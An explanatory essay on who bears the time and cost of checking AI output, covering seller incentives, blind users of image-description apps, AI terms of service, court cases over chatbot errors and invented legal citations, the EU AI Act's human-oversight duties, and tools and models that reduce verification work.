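Suppose someone pays $20 a month for an AI tool and makes 200 checks of two minutes each in that time. The checking takes six hours and 40 minutes. At $15 an hour, that time is worth $100, which brings the tool's monthly cost to $120, of which the seller receives $20.

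Suppose the seller could cut each check to a minute and a half, at a cost of $5 per user per month. The change would save the average user $25 worth of time, so it would be well worth making. But the seller gains only if users pay more, stay longer or recommend the tool. If one user in ten notices the difference and would pay the full $25 for it, the seller can collect at most $2.50 per user on average, and would lose money by making the change. The argument is that sellers will often leave users with checking that would have been cheap to prevent.

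A seller's pricing also affects its incentives. When a user pays for each answer, the seller earns more if the user asks again to make sure. Under a flat subscription, the repeated question adds to the seller's computing bill, which gives the seller some reason to get the answer right the first time.

Oyemike and colleagues make a version of this argument about poor connections. Developers could offer modes that use less data, or small models that run on the phone itself, but the people who need these features live mostly where data is expensive and each user brings in little money. The researchers conclude that companies have no market incentive to design for such users unless governments or public buyers press them to. They infer this from the incentives and didn't study any company's decisions. Their survey is consistent with it, since only 27% of respondents used a paid version of an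 AI tool, and free users can pay for more reliability only by subscribing.

### Do users accept the cost knowingly?

One reply is that nobody has to use these tools. Most people know that AI makes mistakes, as the US survey by Kelley and colleagues found, and someone who keeps using a tool presumably finds its help worth the checking. This is a good reply to the claim that AI users are generally worse off, but it doesn't answer the argument about incentives. Someone who spends $120 in money and time may get $150 worth of help, but if spending $5 would save them $25, it would still be a waste not to do it.

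Some users also have less choice than the reply assumes. *I Don't Trust it, but I Use it* (Johnson, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) reports on seven focus groups with 20 disabled people. Generative AI helped participants act independently and communicate, but it also brought extra work, which the researchers call accessibility taxes. Many participants were sceptical but kept using it out of necessity. An employee required to use AI also has limited choice, and a colleague who receives workslop has none, since someone else decided to use the tool.

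Another reply is that the tool may still save time compared with what people did before. A blind person who doesn't ask an app may have to wait for a sighted person. Suppose reaching a volunteer and explaining the problem takes ten minutes, while an app answers in one. If the user checks one answer in five with a volunteer, the average is three minutes per question, seven fewer than asking a volunteer every time. Volunteers also handle a fifth as many calls.

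This is the right comparison for deciding whether the app helps, and with these invented numbers it clearly does. But it doesn't change the seller's incentive either. The seller can keep the user as long as the total stays under ten minutes, so it may have little reason to cut three minutes to two.

The strongest reply is that competition rewards reliability. A seller whose chatbot became notorious for inventing references would lose customers to a more reliable competitor. Large employers are well placed to demand reliability, because they pay for both the subscription and the hours staff spend checking its output. Translated's rates show how this can work. A company that pays translators for the time they spend checking saves money whenever its machine translation gets easier to check, whereas one that pays a low fixed rate per word saves nothing until it lowers the rate.

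Competition works less well on qualities that buyers can't see. Suppose one chatbot is wrong 4% of the time and its rival 3%. To have an 80% chance of telling them apart by the usual statistical standard, a user would have to check about 5,300 answers from each. At 200 checks a month, that would take more than two years per chatbot, and both would have changed by then. Users can judge speed, price and tone within minutes. Published tests can help users compare accuracy if they resemble what the user does. Employers could learn much more by comparing the experience of thousands of staff, but few of them record checking time, so even the buyers with the strongest motive often don't know how much checking they are paying for.

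Checking can also fall on people other than the customer. Economists call this an externality, meaning a cost to someone outside the transaction. A user who gets tired of checking can switch to another tool, but the relative who reads out labels, the volunteer and the colleague who repairs a report aren't customers, and the seller doesn't hear from them. The argument about unpriced costs is therefore strongest for their time and weakest for a business that measures its own checking and can change suppliers.

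### Payment for feedback

The participant who found it too much trouble to send feedback through an app wanted to be paid for reporting errors, telling Alharbi and colleagues to "pay me well to sit down and honestly give my time and energy". The researchers did pay for the interview itself, giving each participant a $35 gift card for up to an hour.

This is a demand for payment for the report, not for the check. The distinction is reasonable because a person who finds out that a can contains beans benefits from knowing it, whereas a report mostly benefits the developer and other users. A company can also easily tell that it has received a report, while nobody outside the home could verify how long a check took.

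Paying for each report could backfire by rewarding people for sending trivial or invented errors. A fee for a session or a survey, which is what the participant had in mind, avoids most of that problem but would reach only the people a company chose to invite. The participant who enjoyed correcting Be My AI in the chat was happy to do it for nothing, and a developer with enough users like that may see no need to pay anyone. Translators are in a weaker position than either participant, since they have already handed over their corrections as part of the job.

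### Checking as expertise

Alharbi and colleagues object to treating blind people's checking only as a burden. They draw on the disability scholar Rosemarie Garland-Thomson, who uses the word "misfit" for a bad match between a person and their surroundings, not a fault in the person. A wheelchair user, for example, misfits a building with only stairs but fits one with a lift. Garland-Thomson argues that people who often misfit learn things from it that others don't.

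On this view, telling beans from corn by shaking the can is a skill, and so is hearing "Heetos" and thinking of Cheetos. The apps are advertised as "seeing" for blind people, but one participant rejected the idea that seeing is objective and said that blind users know some of the descriptions are wrong. Alharbi and colleagues regard checking as a necessary part of getting visual information from an app, rather than an extra step afterwards. They want developers to learn from these methods and build on them.

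How developers view checking affects what they count as an improvement. A developer who sees it only as wasted time might hide uncertain details so that users have less to think about, while one who respects it would be more likely to give users the raw text "10/01" and let them work out the date.

Praise for the skill can also become a reason not to pay for it. Hospitals took much of nurses' work for granted as care, and a company could praise its users' resourcefulness while leaving them to find its mistakes. The researchers are aware of this problem and also ask whether blind people should have to do this work or would want to. Post-editing shows that recognising work as a professional skill doesn't guarantee a fair rate, even when the people who do it enjoy it.

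The two views lead to similar practical proposals. Alharbi and colleagues suggest that developers should pay disabled people for auditing their apps, and should tell them what changed as a result. They base this on ACCESS SERVER, a design research project that pays disabled people for identifying barriers in cultural institutions and forwards their reports anonymously. It also offers optional templates so that they don't have to write complaints from scratch.

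## Whom do laws, contracts and courts hold responsible for checking?

AI companies' contracts make the user responsible for checking. Courts also hold lawyers responsible, but a Canadian tribunal did not expect an airline's customer to check what the airline's chatbot said. From December 2027, European Union (EU) law will require organisations to assign trained people to oversee some high-risk AI systems. None of these rules sets a minimum time for checking or requires anyone to record how long it took.

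### What users agree to

In most countries, individual ChatGPT users accept OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which took effect on 1 January. (Most European users have separate terms.) The terms require users to check output before they use or share it: "You must evaluate Output for accuracy and appropriateness for your use case". Users also agree to use the output at their "sole risk".

Other companies use similar wording. Google tells users of its research assistant, NotebookLM, to "Carefully evaluate all output", according to ConductAtlas, a site that compares companies' policies. Microsoft's terms for its Copilot assistant, last updated in October 2025 according to TechDaily's *AI Companies Warn Users Not to Rely on AI Outputs*, described Copilot as "for entertainment purposes only" and advised people not to rely on it for anything important.

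Read literally, OpenAI's clause would require users to check a birthday poem as well as a tax calculation, although the phrase "appropriateness for your use case" leaves some room for common sense. OpenAI is unlikely to pursue anyone for skipping a check. The clause matters more when an error causes a loss and the user seeks compensation, because OpenAI can reply that the user agreed to check.

OpenAI also limits its total liability to $100 or what the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever is more. Someone who pays $20 a month could therefore recover at most $240, and a free user $100. The terms rule out class actions, in which many people with small losses sue together. If an error cost 10,000 people $50 each, few would find it worth bringing a claim alone. Some countries and states do not allow such limits, and OpenAI acknowledges that parts of its terms may not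 apply there.

Another clause lets OpenAI use people's feedback "without restriction or compensation". The blind app user who wanted good pay for reporting errors would need a separate agreement to get it.

Developers who build an app on OpenAI's models accept OpenAI's *Business Terms*, which make the business customer "solely responsible" for evaluating the output. This works for a company whose staff read a report before they publish it, but it works poorly for a visual assistance tool, because nobody at the developer checks a description before the blind user hears it. The developer can test the app in advance, but only the user, or somebody helping the user, can check a particular description when the user needs it.

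### What a warning does in law

A notice that AI can make mistakes may help a company in court, but it isn't a complete defence. Its effect depends on the country and the type of claim. In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the claim was for negligent misrepresentation, and the customer had to prove five things:

- the company owed the customer a duty of care;
- its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading;
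- it made the statement negligently;
- the customer reasonably relied on the statement;
- the customer lost something as a result.

A warning mostly affects the fourth point, because the company can argue that a customer who had seen it should not have relied on the answer without checking. But a false answer is still false, and the warning doesn't by itself end the company's duty to take care. The argument is also weak against someone who never saw the warning, such as a client who receives a report that a consultant drafted with AI.

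### A customer who did not have to check

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. According to the site's chatbot, customers who had already travelled could still apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the date on their ticket. This answer was wrong, but it linked to a page with the correct rule, which was that the airline gave no such discount after the trip. Moffatt also phoned Air Canada to ask how large the discount would be, but there was no evidence that the employee mentioned the rule.

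Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the right information on the other page. The tribunal replied that the airline had given no reason to expect its customers to "double-check" one part of its website against another. It also rejected what it took to be a suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. It awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. (The damages seem to be $10 too low. The two tickets cost $794.98 and $845.38, which comes to $1,640.36, but the decision gives the total as $1,630.36.)

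Following the link would have taken perhaps a minute and could have saved $650. Even if the chatbot had only a 1% chance of being wrong, the check was worth about $6.50, so it would easily have passed the earlier test of whether a check is worthwhile. The tribunal instead asked whether Moffatt had any reason to think that one part of the website was less accurate than another. A practical argument also supports its answer, since Air Canada could correct the chatbot once, whereas every customer would have to check separately.

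The decision has limited reach. As Business Law Today notes, it did not come from a court. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so it may not have been a language model. The airline also referred to its contract terms without submitting them, so the tribunal never had to decide whether a clear disclaimer would have protected the airline.

Air Canada was also answering its own customer's question about its own fares. If ChatGPT had given Moffatt the same wrong answer, it would have come from OpenAI, which does not set the fares and whose terms would have required Moffatt to check. The decision gives little guidance on how a claim against OpenAI would end.

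### Lawyers and invented citations

Lawyers must verify their citations whether or not they use AI, as the Nebraska Supreme Court reiterated in *State v. Smith*, decided on 4 December 2026. The court found two invented cases in a brief for a criminal appeal. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that the lawyer admitted not checking enough but denied using generative AI to write the section containing them. The court did not determine where the citations came from. It referred the matter to its disciplinary counsel and removed from the brief both the citations and the arguments attached to them, so the client lost those arguments because of the lawyer's inadequate checking.

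The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a worldwide database of decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on material invented by AI. It held 712 decisions at the end of 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). A separate British tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October 2026 (Lee, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026).

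The number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth so far. Charlotin attributes the fall mostly to better AI models and tools, and doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered.

But the fall may be smaller than it looks. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years, yet the database held only 712 when 2025 ended. Charlotin presumably found more than 200 of the older cases later, and he may find more from recent months too. The fourth quarter was also little more than half over, and at the same rate it would end with about 200 cases.

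Courts treat people who represent themselves more leniently than lawyers. In a copy of the database from May 2026, the 50 most recent entries included 28 self-represented people and 18 lawyers. None of the 28 had a financial penalty listed, and 16 received a warning. Nine of the 18 lawyers had financial penalties listed, from $1,000 to $17,200. This seems fair, since someone without legal training may not know how to look up a case or recognise a false summary of one. But not checking can still hurt their case. In another dispute, the tribunal that excused Moffatt from checking Air Canada's chatbot ignored a self-represented person's argument because they had supported it with an invented case.

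Some entries in the database concern people whose job includes catching other people's errors. Georgia's Supreme Court barred a prosecutor from appearing before it for six months and threw out a trial court's order. The database lists both the prosecutor and the judge in that case as having used AI. A Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because the award relied on sources that did not exist.

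The largest sums often go to whoever dealt with the false citations. In June 2026 a Canadian lawyer had to pay $31,150 in costs to the Law Society of Ontario. An expert cited in Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) said this was the highest figure from any Canadian court or tribunal. In New York, a federal judge imposed sanctions that ended a case, and later ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations (Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*). This is a rare example of people being paid for finding errors in someone else's AI output, although they first had to seek the money themselves.

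Having little time to check a filing may reduce a lawyer's penalty without excusing the lawyer. A federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional rules by filing a brief with citations invented by AI. One of them, the local counsel, had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only the other two, as Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports.

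A good AI policy may protect a firm more than it protects the person who signs the document. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who led his firm's AI subcommittee and cited real cases with fake quotations. When he learned the quotations were fake, he removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate description of the cases in place. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 himself and spared the firm, which had a policy on AI and had given training to over 200 staff.

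A proper repair would have required opening the decisions and checking the argument against them. Feigh cites research in which people were less likely to fix a mistake they had found if fixing it took more work. Real cases that are described falsely are also harder to catch than invented ones, because a quick search for the name will show that the case exists.

Lawyers who pay for a specialised tool still have a duty to check its output. Charlotin's database lists cases involving CoCounsel and LexisNexis's Protégé, both made for legal work. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues in which legal research tools that look up real documents still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, though current versions may do better.

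### Billing for the check

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in 2024, explains what lawyers can charge for when they use AI. A lawyer who bills by the hour can charge for time spent instructing the tool and reviewing its draft. The lawyer can't charge for hours the tool saved or, in most cases, for time spent learning to use it. The opinion is advisory, and each state sets its own rules for lawyers.

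Suppose a brief takes a lawyer five hours to write without AI, but with AI it takes 15 minutes to write instructions and two hours to check the draft. At $300 an hour, the client pays $675 instead of $1,500, and $600 of that is for checking. The check appears on the invoice, which makes it far more visible than most verification labour. Under a fixed fee, the lawyer earns nothing extra for a longer check, and neither do translators who are paid a fixed rate per word.

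The UNC Law Library also describes a 2026 change to one US state's court rules, which now require filings to include verification that the legal authorities in them "exist and are accurately cited". A lawyer can give this assurance without recording who did the check or how long it took.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act gives organisations more of the responsibility for checking, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that rank job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. It distinguishes between the provider, which develops a system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it.

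According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply the system in a form that lets its overseers understand what it can and can't do, notice when it goes wrong and interpret its output correctly. It must also let them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Awareness may not be enough, since the blind people in the grocery experiment knew they were looking for errors and still missed about half.

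According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must choose overseers who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". They must also monitor the system, stop using it if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk, and report serious incidents.

"Support" could reasonably include time, but Article 26 does not mention time for checking and leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. A recruiter who had to review 200 ranked applications in an eight-hour day would have 2.4 minutes for each. A regulator might argue that this isn't adequate support, but the article sets no minimum. The deployer must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, but these would not record checks made elsewhere, such as a phone call to a former employer.

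The Commission must issue guidelines on both articles, which could cover time in more detail. Without them, firms may do very little. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that teams asked to document human oversight tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough.

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face from a street camera against a database. With some exceptions, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 also forbids police from making a decision that harms someone's legal position based solely on such a search of recorded material. Police must document each use in the case file, but they do not have to record how long anyone spent checking the match.

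These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities that companies needed were behind schedule.

| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses, such as recruitment (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems that are part of regulated products, or are such products themselves (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |

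Most systems already in use by those dates will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. A recruiter whose employer buys a system in 2026 and never significantly changes its design may therefore never gain the rights to training and support that the Act gives overseers.

Ordinary users are outside these rules. VDE, a German technology association, explains that the definition of a deployer excludes anyone using AI for "a personal non-professional activity". A blind person who uses an app to read their post at home is therefore neither a deployer nor an overseer. An employee who drafts emails with a chatbot is using it professionally, but that use isn't normally high-risk, so the employer doesn't have to appoint anybody to oversee it.

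One duty does extend to ordinary tools at work. The Act originally required organisations to ensure that staff who use AI know enough about it. Since the July amendment, they only have to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. Those measures might include a course on checking AI output, but organisations don't have to give staff time to do the checks.

### Responsibility without control

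The recruiter with 2.4 minutes per application is in the "responsibility-authority double bind" that the cognitive engineer David Woods described in 1985. Feigh explains this as a situation in which an automated system has authority in practice while a person remains responsible for the result. The recruiter can in principle reject the system's ranking, but they would need a reason and may not have time to find one, so in most cases the ranking will determine the outcome. If the ranking turns out to discriminate against older applicants, the recruiter may still have to explain why they approved it.

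Article 26 deals with part of this problem by requiring overseers to have authority, but permission to overrule a system is of little use to someone who can't tell when it is wrong.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator similarly absorbs the blame when a complex system fails, which protects the system and the organisations behind it. Her examples include the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Much of the public blame fell on the pilots, although the plane's automation had also contributed to the crash.

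Elish's idea fits some AI users much better than others. A lawyer who cites an invented case chose to use the tool, or at least chose to sign the brief, and could have found the error by looking up the case. If that takes three minutes, a brief with ten citations needs half an hour. It is reasonable to blame the lawyer for skipping this. The Delaware local counsel is harder to judge, because other people decided how late the brief would arrive. The clearest fit for Elish's idea would be an employee whose manager sets a target that leaves no time for checking and then disciplines the employee for an error.

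### Is AI like a junior colleague?

People often reply that none of this is new, because professionals have always answered for work they delegate. A senior lawyer who signs a junior's brief is responsible for its citations, and can't blame the junior if they turn out to be made up. On this view, someone who lets an AI tool write the brief should be equally responsible. This is a good argument for holding lawyers responsible, and the Nebraska court did not need a special rule about AI to do so.

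But supervising a person differs from supervising AI in ways that affect how much checking is possible. A senior lawyer who has worked with a junior for a year knows roughly what they get wrong, and can ask how sure they are about a case. Feigh compares AI to an extraordinarily fast and polished intern that delivers good and bad work in the same confident voice and gives few clues about where to look. AI also bears no responsibility for the consequences, whereas a human junior who invents a case may lose their job, which is a strong reason not to do it.

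AI tools can also draft briefs faster than lawyers can check them. A junior might spend two days on a brief that a senior lawyer can review in two hours, so one senior lawyer can keep up with several juniors. An AI tool that drafts a brief in ten minutes can produce 12 while the lawyer reviews one, and the lawyer is responsible for every brief they sign.

Senior professionals can also usually decide what to delegate, and their pay reflects the responsibility. Many employees who use AI have neither advantage. Feigh argues that employers who hold workers accountable for AI-assisted work must give them the time, training and authority to verify it. Article 26 will require training and authority for high-risk systems but does not mention time, and it requires none of the three for an employee using an ordinary chatbot.

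The comparison doesn't apply to people using AI at home. A blind person who asks ChatGPT to read a medicine label isn't supervising anybody's work, and may have no one nearby to confirm what it says. OpenAI's terms still give them the same duty to evaluate the answer as a sighted person who can read the label.

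## Can better tools and better models reduce the work?

Better tools can help users check faster and notice more errors, and paid checkers can do some of the checking before an answer reaches users. Newer models also make fewer mistakes. But users still need to check answers when a mistake would be serious, and AI agents can produce more than people have time to check.

### Comparing nine descriptions at once

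Blind people often run a photograph through several apps and compare the results, which takes time and means remembering what each app said. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, tested a tool that does this for them. (An MLLM, or multimodal large language model, can take pictures as well as text as input.)

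The tool sends a picture and a question to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, three times each. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then merges the nine descriptions. It splits them into single claims, such as "the shirt is red", and groups the claims about the same thing. It joins conflicting claims with "or". The user might hear that a table top is marble, glass or wood, and how many descriptions support each version. The tool also provides a shorter summary of where the descriptions match, where they conflict and what appears in only one of them.

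The 15 participants were blind or had some light perception, and all had used AI image descriptions before. Chen and colleagues chose nine difficult images, six from a collection of blind people's photographs and three from Reddit. Each participant got a single description for three images, a list of nine descriptions for another three, and the merged description and summary for the rest. They had up to four minutes per image to point out unreliable claims, meaning those that were wrong, could not be confirmed from the picture, or were matters of opinion.

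| | One description | List of nine | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged per image | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Rated reliability (out of 7) | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |
| Total claims flagged | 24 | 101 | 118 |
| Wrong claims flagged | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| Speculative claims flagged | 11 | 27 | 28 |
| False alarms | 5 | 17 | 13 |

The remaining flags were for opinions or irrelevant comments.

Participants flagged nearly five times as many claims with the merged version as with a single description. Nine descriptions contain more claims than one, and therefore more errors to find, so participants did not necessarily catch five times the share of errors. False alarms also became more common, although they made up a smaller share of all flags (11% with the merged version, 21% with a single description). One participant flagged a correct mention of Romania on a map because only some of the models had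 included it.

When participants had several descriptions, nearly everything they flagged was an inconsistency. With only one, they mostly looked for missing details or hesitant wording. One person trusted a description of a graph because it contained no "perhaps" or "there may be", but that description was among the least accurate in the study.

The lower reliability ratings are harder to interpret, because doubting a description is useful if it is wrong but wastes time if it is right. The tool can also falsely reassure users, since different models often make the same errors. One participant felt "pretty secure" about anything all the models agreed on.

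Thirteen of the 15 participants found the list too much to process, and 11 liked the short summary best. Even with the merged version, ten photographs a day at four minutes each would take 40 minutes. Most people would probably save the tool for important questions. When participants tried it on their own pictures, 14 of the 18 concerned something with serious consequences, such as healthcare or the path of a tornado.

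VerifAI, a prototype by five undergraduates, compares a model's answers without showing the comparison to the user. According to the University of Maryland's *TRAILS Summer Fellows Develop Technology to Enhance Reliability in AI Responses* (2025), the app sends a model the same question about a photograph many times and measures how similar the answers are. It gives the user an answer if they are similar enough, and otherwise suggests taking another photograph or asking a person.

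This saves the user from reading nine descriptions. But VerifAI uses only one model, GPT-4o, so it would not catch a mistake that the model makes every time. The user would also miss the minority answers, one of which might be right. The university's article gives no figures for how many errors the app catches.

### Should an app state its confidence?

An app could also reduce checking by telling the user how likely its answer is to be right. The blind people Alharbi and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether this would help. One thought it would save time when reading documents, because if the score were 80% they would know to find a person instead. Another, who had an app describe their cat as a rattlesnake, would have preferred to hear "10% rattlesnake", which might at least have suggested that something about the fur looked like a snake.

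A third participant doubted that the numbers could mean anything. An app has only its own reading of a letter, so it can't compare the result with the original. This is a good reason not to take a score on trust, but a developer could test the scores on letters with known contents. If the app gave 1,000 readings a score of 90% and about 900 were right, the scores would be informative, even though no user could confirm the score for a particular letter. Alharbi and colleagues recommend explaining how an app calculates its ratings.

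A single score also doesn't show where the errors are. If an app reads 99% of the words in a 300-word letter correctly, three are wrong, and one of them could be the amount due. One participant therefore wanted the app to mark uncertain parts of the document with a word such as "possible". Chen and colleagues say that the models behind many apps don't give outside developers confidence scores, which is partly why they compared several answers instead.

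Some participants did not want any of this information. One said that an app either worked or didn't, and that they were too busy to study why. Another, thinking of AI systems that misjudge people's race, wanted developers to fix the error rather than explain it.

Dey and colleagues propose that apps could have a more cautious mode for medicine, money and navigation. Either the user or the app could turn it on. This might stop someone who has found an app right about shirts from trusting it with a prescription. But an app that chose the mode itself would first have to recognise that a photograph showed a prescription.

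Users can also come to trust confidence scores too much. *Believing without Seeing* (2025), which develops quality scores for AI explanations of images, warns of this risk. URCam, the app in the grocery experiment, withheld labels when its confidence was low, but 24% of the labels it gave were still wrong.

As with warnings, the designs people prefer may not be the ones that work best. Liu and colleagues cite research in which the designs that most reduced overreliance were the ones people liked least.

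As an alternative to scores, *Beyond Being Accurate* describes ImageExplorer, which lets blind people explore an image by touch, in layers. In an earlier study, participants became more sceptical of AI errors when they explored images this way than when they read a caption.

### Getting a better photograph

An app can prevent some errors by helping the user take a better picture. Seeing AI had a feature for this when Alharbi and colleagues held their interviews, but participants found it frustrating, and one said it felt like a game. The feature announced which edges of a page were visible, so a user who heard "top left corner" had to work out that the camera should move right and then guess how far.

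Participants suggested that the app should say where to move the camera, as a human helper does. One recalled an Aira agent saying "go more to the left" and "closer to your screen". If the words on a medicine bottle were cut off at the edge of the picture, the app could ask the user to rotate the bottle. Be My AI sometimes said afterwards that a picture was unclear, but participants wanted to know while they were taking it.

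Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues found the same problem in a later version of Be My AI, which offered little or no camera guidance. Conversations typically had three turns, but some had as many as 21, and they tended to be longer when people needed several attempts to take a usable picture. Better guidance could save this time even if the model made just as many mistakes with good photographs.

Guidance would also help the people Sakib and colleagues found blaming themselves for a model's mistakes. If the app confirmed that the whole label was sharp and in the frame, a user who got an odd answer would have more reason to suspect the model.

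### Paying blind people to test apps

Alharbi and colleagues propose paying disabled people to audit the apps. The auditors would collect descriptions that need improvement and identify objects that the apps need more training to recognise. They would also cover languages and cultural objects that the apps handle badly. Developers would have to explain how they would use people's data.

An audit would meet the demand for paid error reporting. It would also make some of the work visible, because it would have a budget, a schedule and a written result. But blind testers can report only the errors they notice, and participants in the grocery experiment missed about half. Developers would therefore need to include items with known answers or have sighted people check a sample.

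The research by Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues gives some idea of the cost, although it wasn't an audit. The 11 participants each received $300 for an estimated 15 hours, which included thinking about the app's answers and describing what they had wanted from them. They contributed 418 interactions, at about $8 per interaction. The researchers have published the collection, so other developers can use it too.

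A developer with a million users could easily afford $8 per tested answer. An audit that saved each of those users one two-minute check would save more than 33,000 hours in total, but it couldn't replace users' checks of particular answers.

### A named checker before release

When many people use the same AI output, one person can check it before the others see it. *Verified, not generated* studied this arrangement in a compulsory first-year economics course at a British university. In 2024/25, the lecturer for the macroeconomics half used Google's NotebookLM to turn slides and readings into podcasts, lists of questions and answers, and study guides. A graduate teaching assistant checked everything against the course materials and rewrote the prompts or regenerated sections that were vague or didn't fit the course. The first drafts were usable but not good enough to release.

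Students received the materials with the label "AI-generated and academically verified" and the assistant's name. The microeconomics half had no such materials, and neither half had them the year before, so the researchers could compare how marks changed in each half between two groups of 85 students.

The number of macroeconomics students with marks below 60%, an important boundary for British degrees, fell from 20 to 9, while the number in microeconomics rose from 6 to 16. If the macroeconomics number had also risen by 10, it would have been 30 instead of 9. The estimated effect is therefore a reduction of 21 students, or 24.7 percentage points.

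The average effect of 2.34 marks out of 50 is less certain. Macroeconomics marks rose by only 0.73, and the rest of the effect comes from a fall in microeconomics marks. When the researchers removed the five students with the lowest macroeconomics marks in the earlier year, the average effect dropped to 1.56 marks and was no longer statistically significant. The effect at the 60% boundary remained, at about 21 percentage points.

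These results fit the researchers' view that checking AI output is hardest for weaker students, who know less about the subject. But no group received the same materials unchecked, so the study can't show how much of the benefit came from the checking. Extra podcasts and practice questions might have helped weaker students even unchecked. Students may also have spent more time revising macroeconomics because it had better materials, at the expense of microeconomics.

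One assistant estimated that producing and checking the materials took only about 30 minutes a week, or 2.5 hours over five weeks, and that most of this time went to checking. However, the paper cites research showing that universities often leave such work out of staff workloads. Naming the checker makes the work visible to students, but the university still has to allow paid time for it.

The label's value depends on the checking behind it. Several students said they trusted the materials because they knew the graduate teaching assistant (GTA), and one said, "I don't trust an AI. But I do trust my GTA." If the assistant had to check ten times as much material in the same 30 minutes, the checks would become superficial but the label would look the same. The researchers recommend recording who checked what, and when.

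This approach works for a study guide that 85 people will read, but not for a description that an app produces on the spot for one blind person.

### Fewer errors and fewer guesses

Newer models do make fewer errors. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, it first announced a hallucination rate of 4.2%, compared with 12.2% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Later that day OpenAI changed the figures to 2% and 9.4%, saying it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of performance. The error rate fell by about two-thirds on the first figures and four-fifths on the second. But the correction halved the new model's published rate, so users can learn little about p, the chance that an answer is wrong, from a single headline figure.

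Models can also save users trouble by declining to answer when they lack the answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, measures this with a test called AA-Omniscience. It has 6,000 expert-level questions on subjects such as law, health and engineering, according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*. Models gain points for right answers, lose points for wrong ones, and lose none for declining. A score of zero means a model gave as many wrong answers as right ones.

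The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that only four of 40 models scored above zero when the test came out in November 2025, and that Google's Gemini 3 Pro led with 13. By autumn 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 54 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 48.

Models still differ greatly in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it fails to answer correctly. In autumn 2026, this rate was 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. The rate leaves out the questions a model got right, so 59% doesn't mean that most of GPT-6.2 Astra's answers were wrong. OpenAI's announcement of the earlier GPT-6 Astra gave a figure of 2%, but it came from a different test and isn't comparable.

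The rates were 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5. If the overall score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, these figures imply roughly the following results:

| Out of 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 |

(The rows don't add up to 100 because of rounding.) Claude Opus 5.5 answers more questions correctly but also gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. Someone who relied on every answer would be misled about 7% of the time by the first model and 21% by the second.

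Which model saves more work depends on how much time a wrong answer wastes. If the user checks none of the answers and takes five minutes to look up each question that a model declines, Gemini 4 Carbon would require about 98 more minutes of lookups but give about 13 fewer wrong answers. It would save time overall if a wrong answer wasted more than about eight minutes of the user's time.

These questions are deliberately hard, so error rates for everyday questions are probably much lower. But the example shows why declining to answer can help. The user still has to find the information, but at least knows it is missing.

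### When software can do the checking

For some tasks, software can check AI output more thoroughly than a person. A mathematician can have AI write a proof in a formal language and run it through a proof checker, a program that tests whether each step follows from the ones before. If the program accepts a 500-page proof, nobody has to read every page looking for mistakes.

A proof checker covers every step of a proof, but somebody still has to make sure that the formal statement, which is usually far shorter than the proof, matches what the mathematician meant to prove. Programmers similarly use automatic tests to find out whether code works, but these cover only the cases that somebody thought to include.

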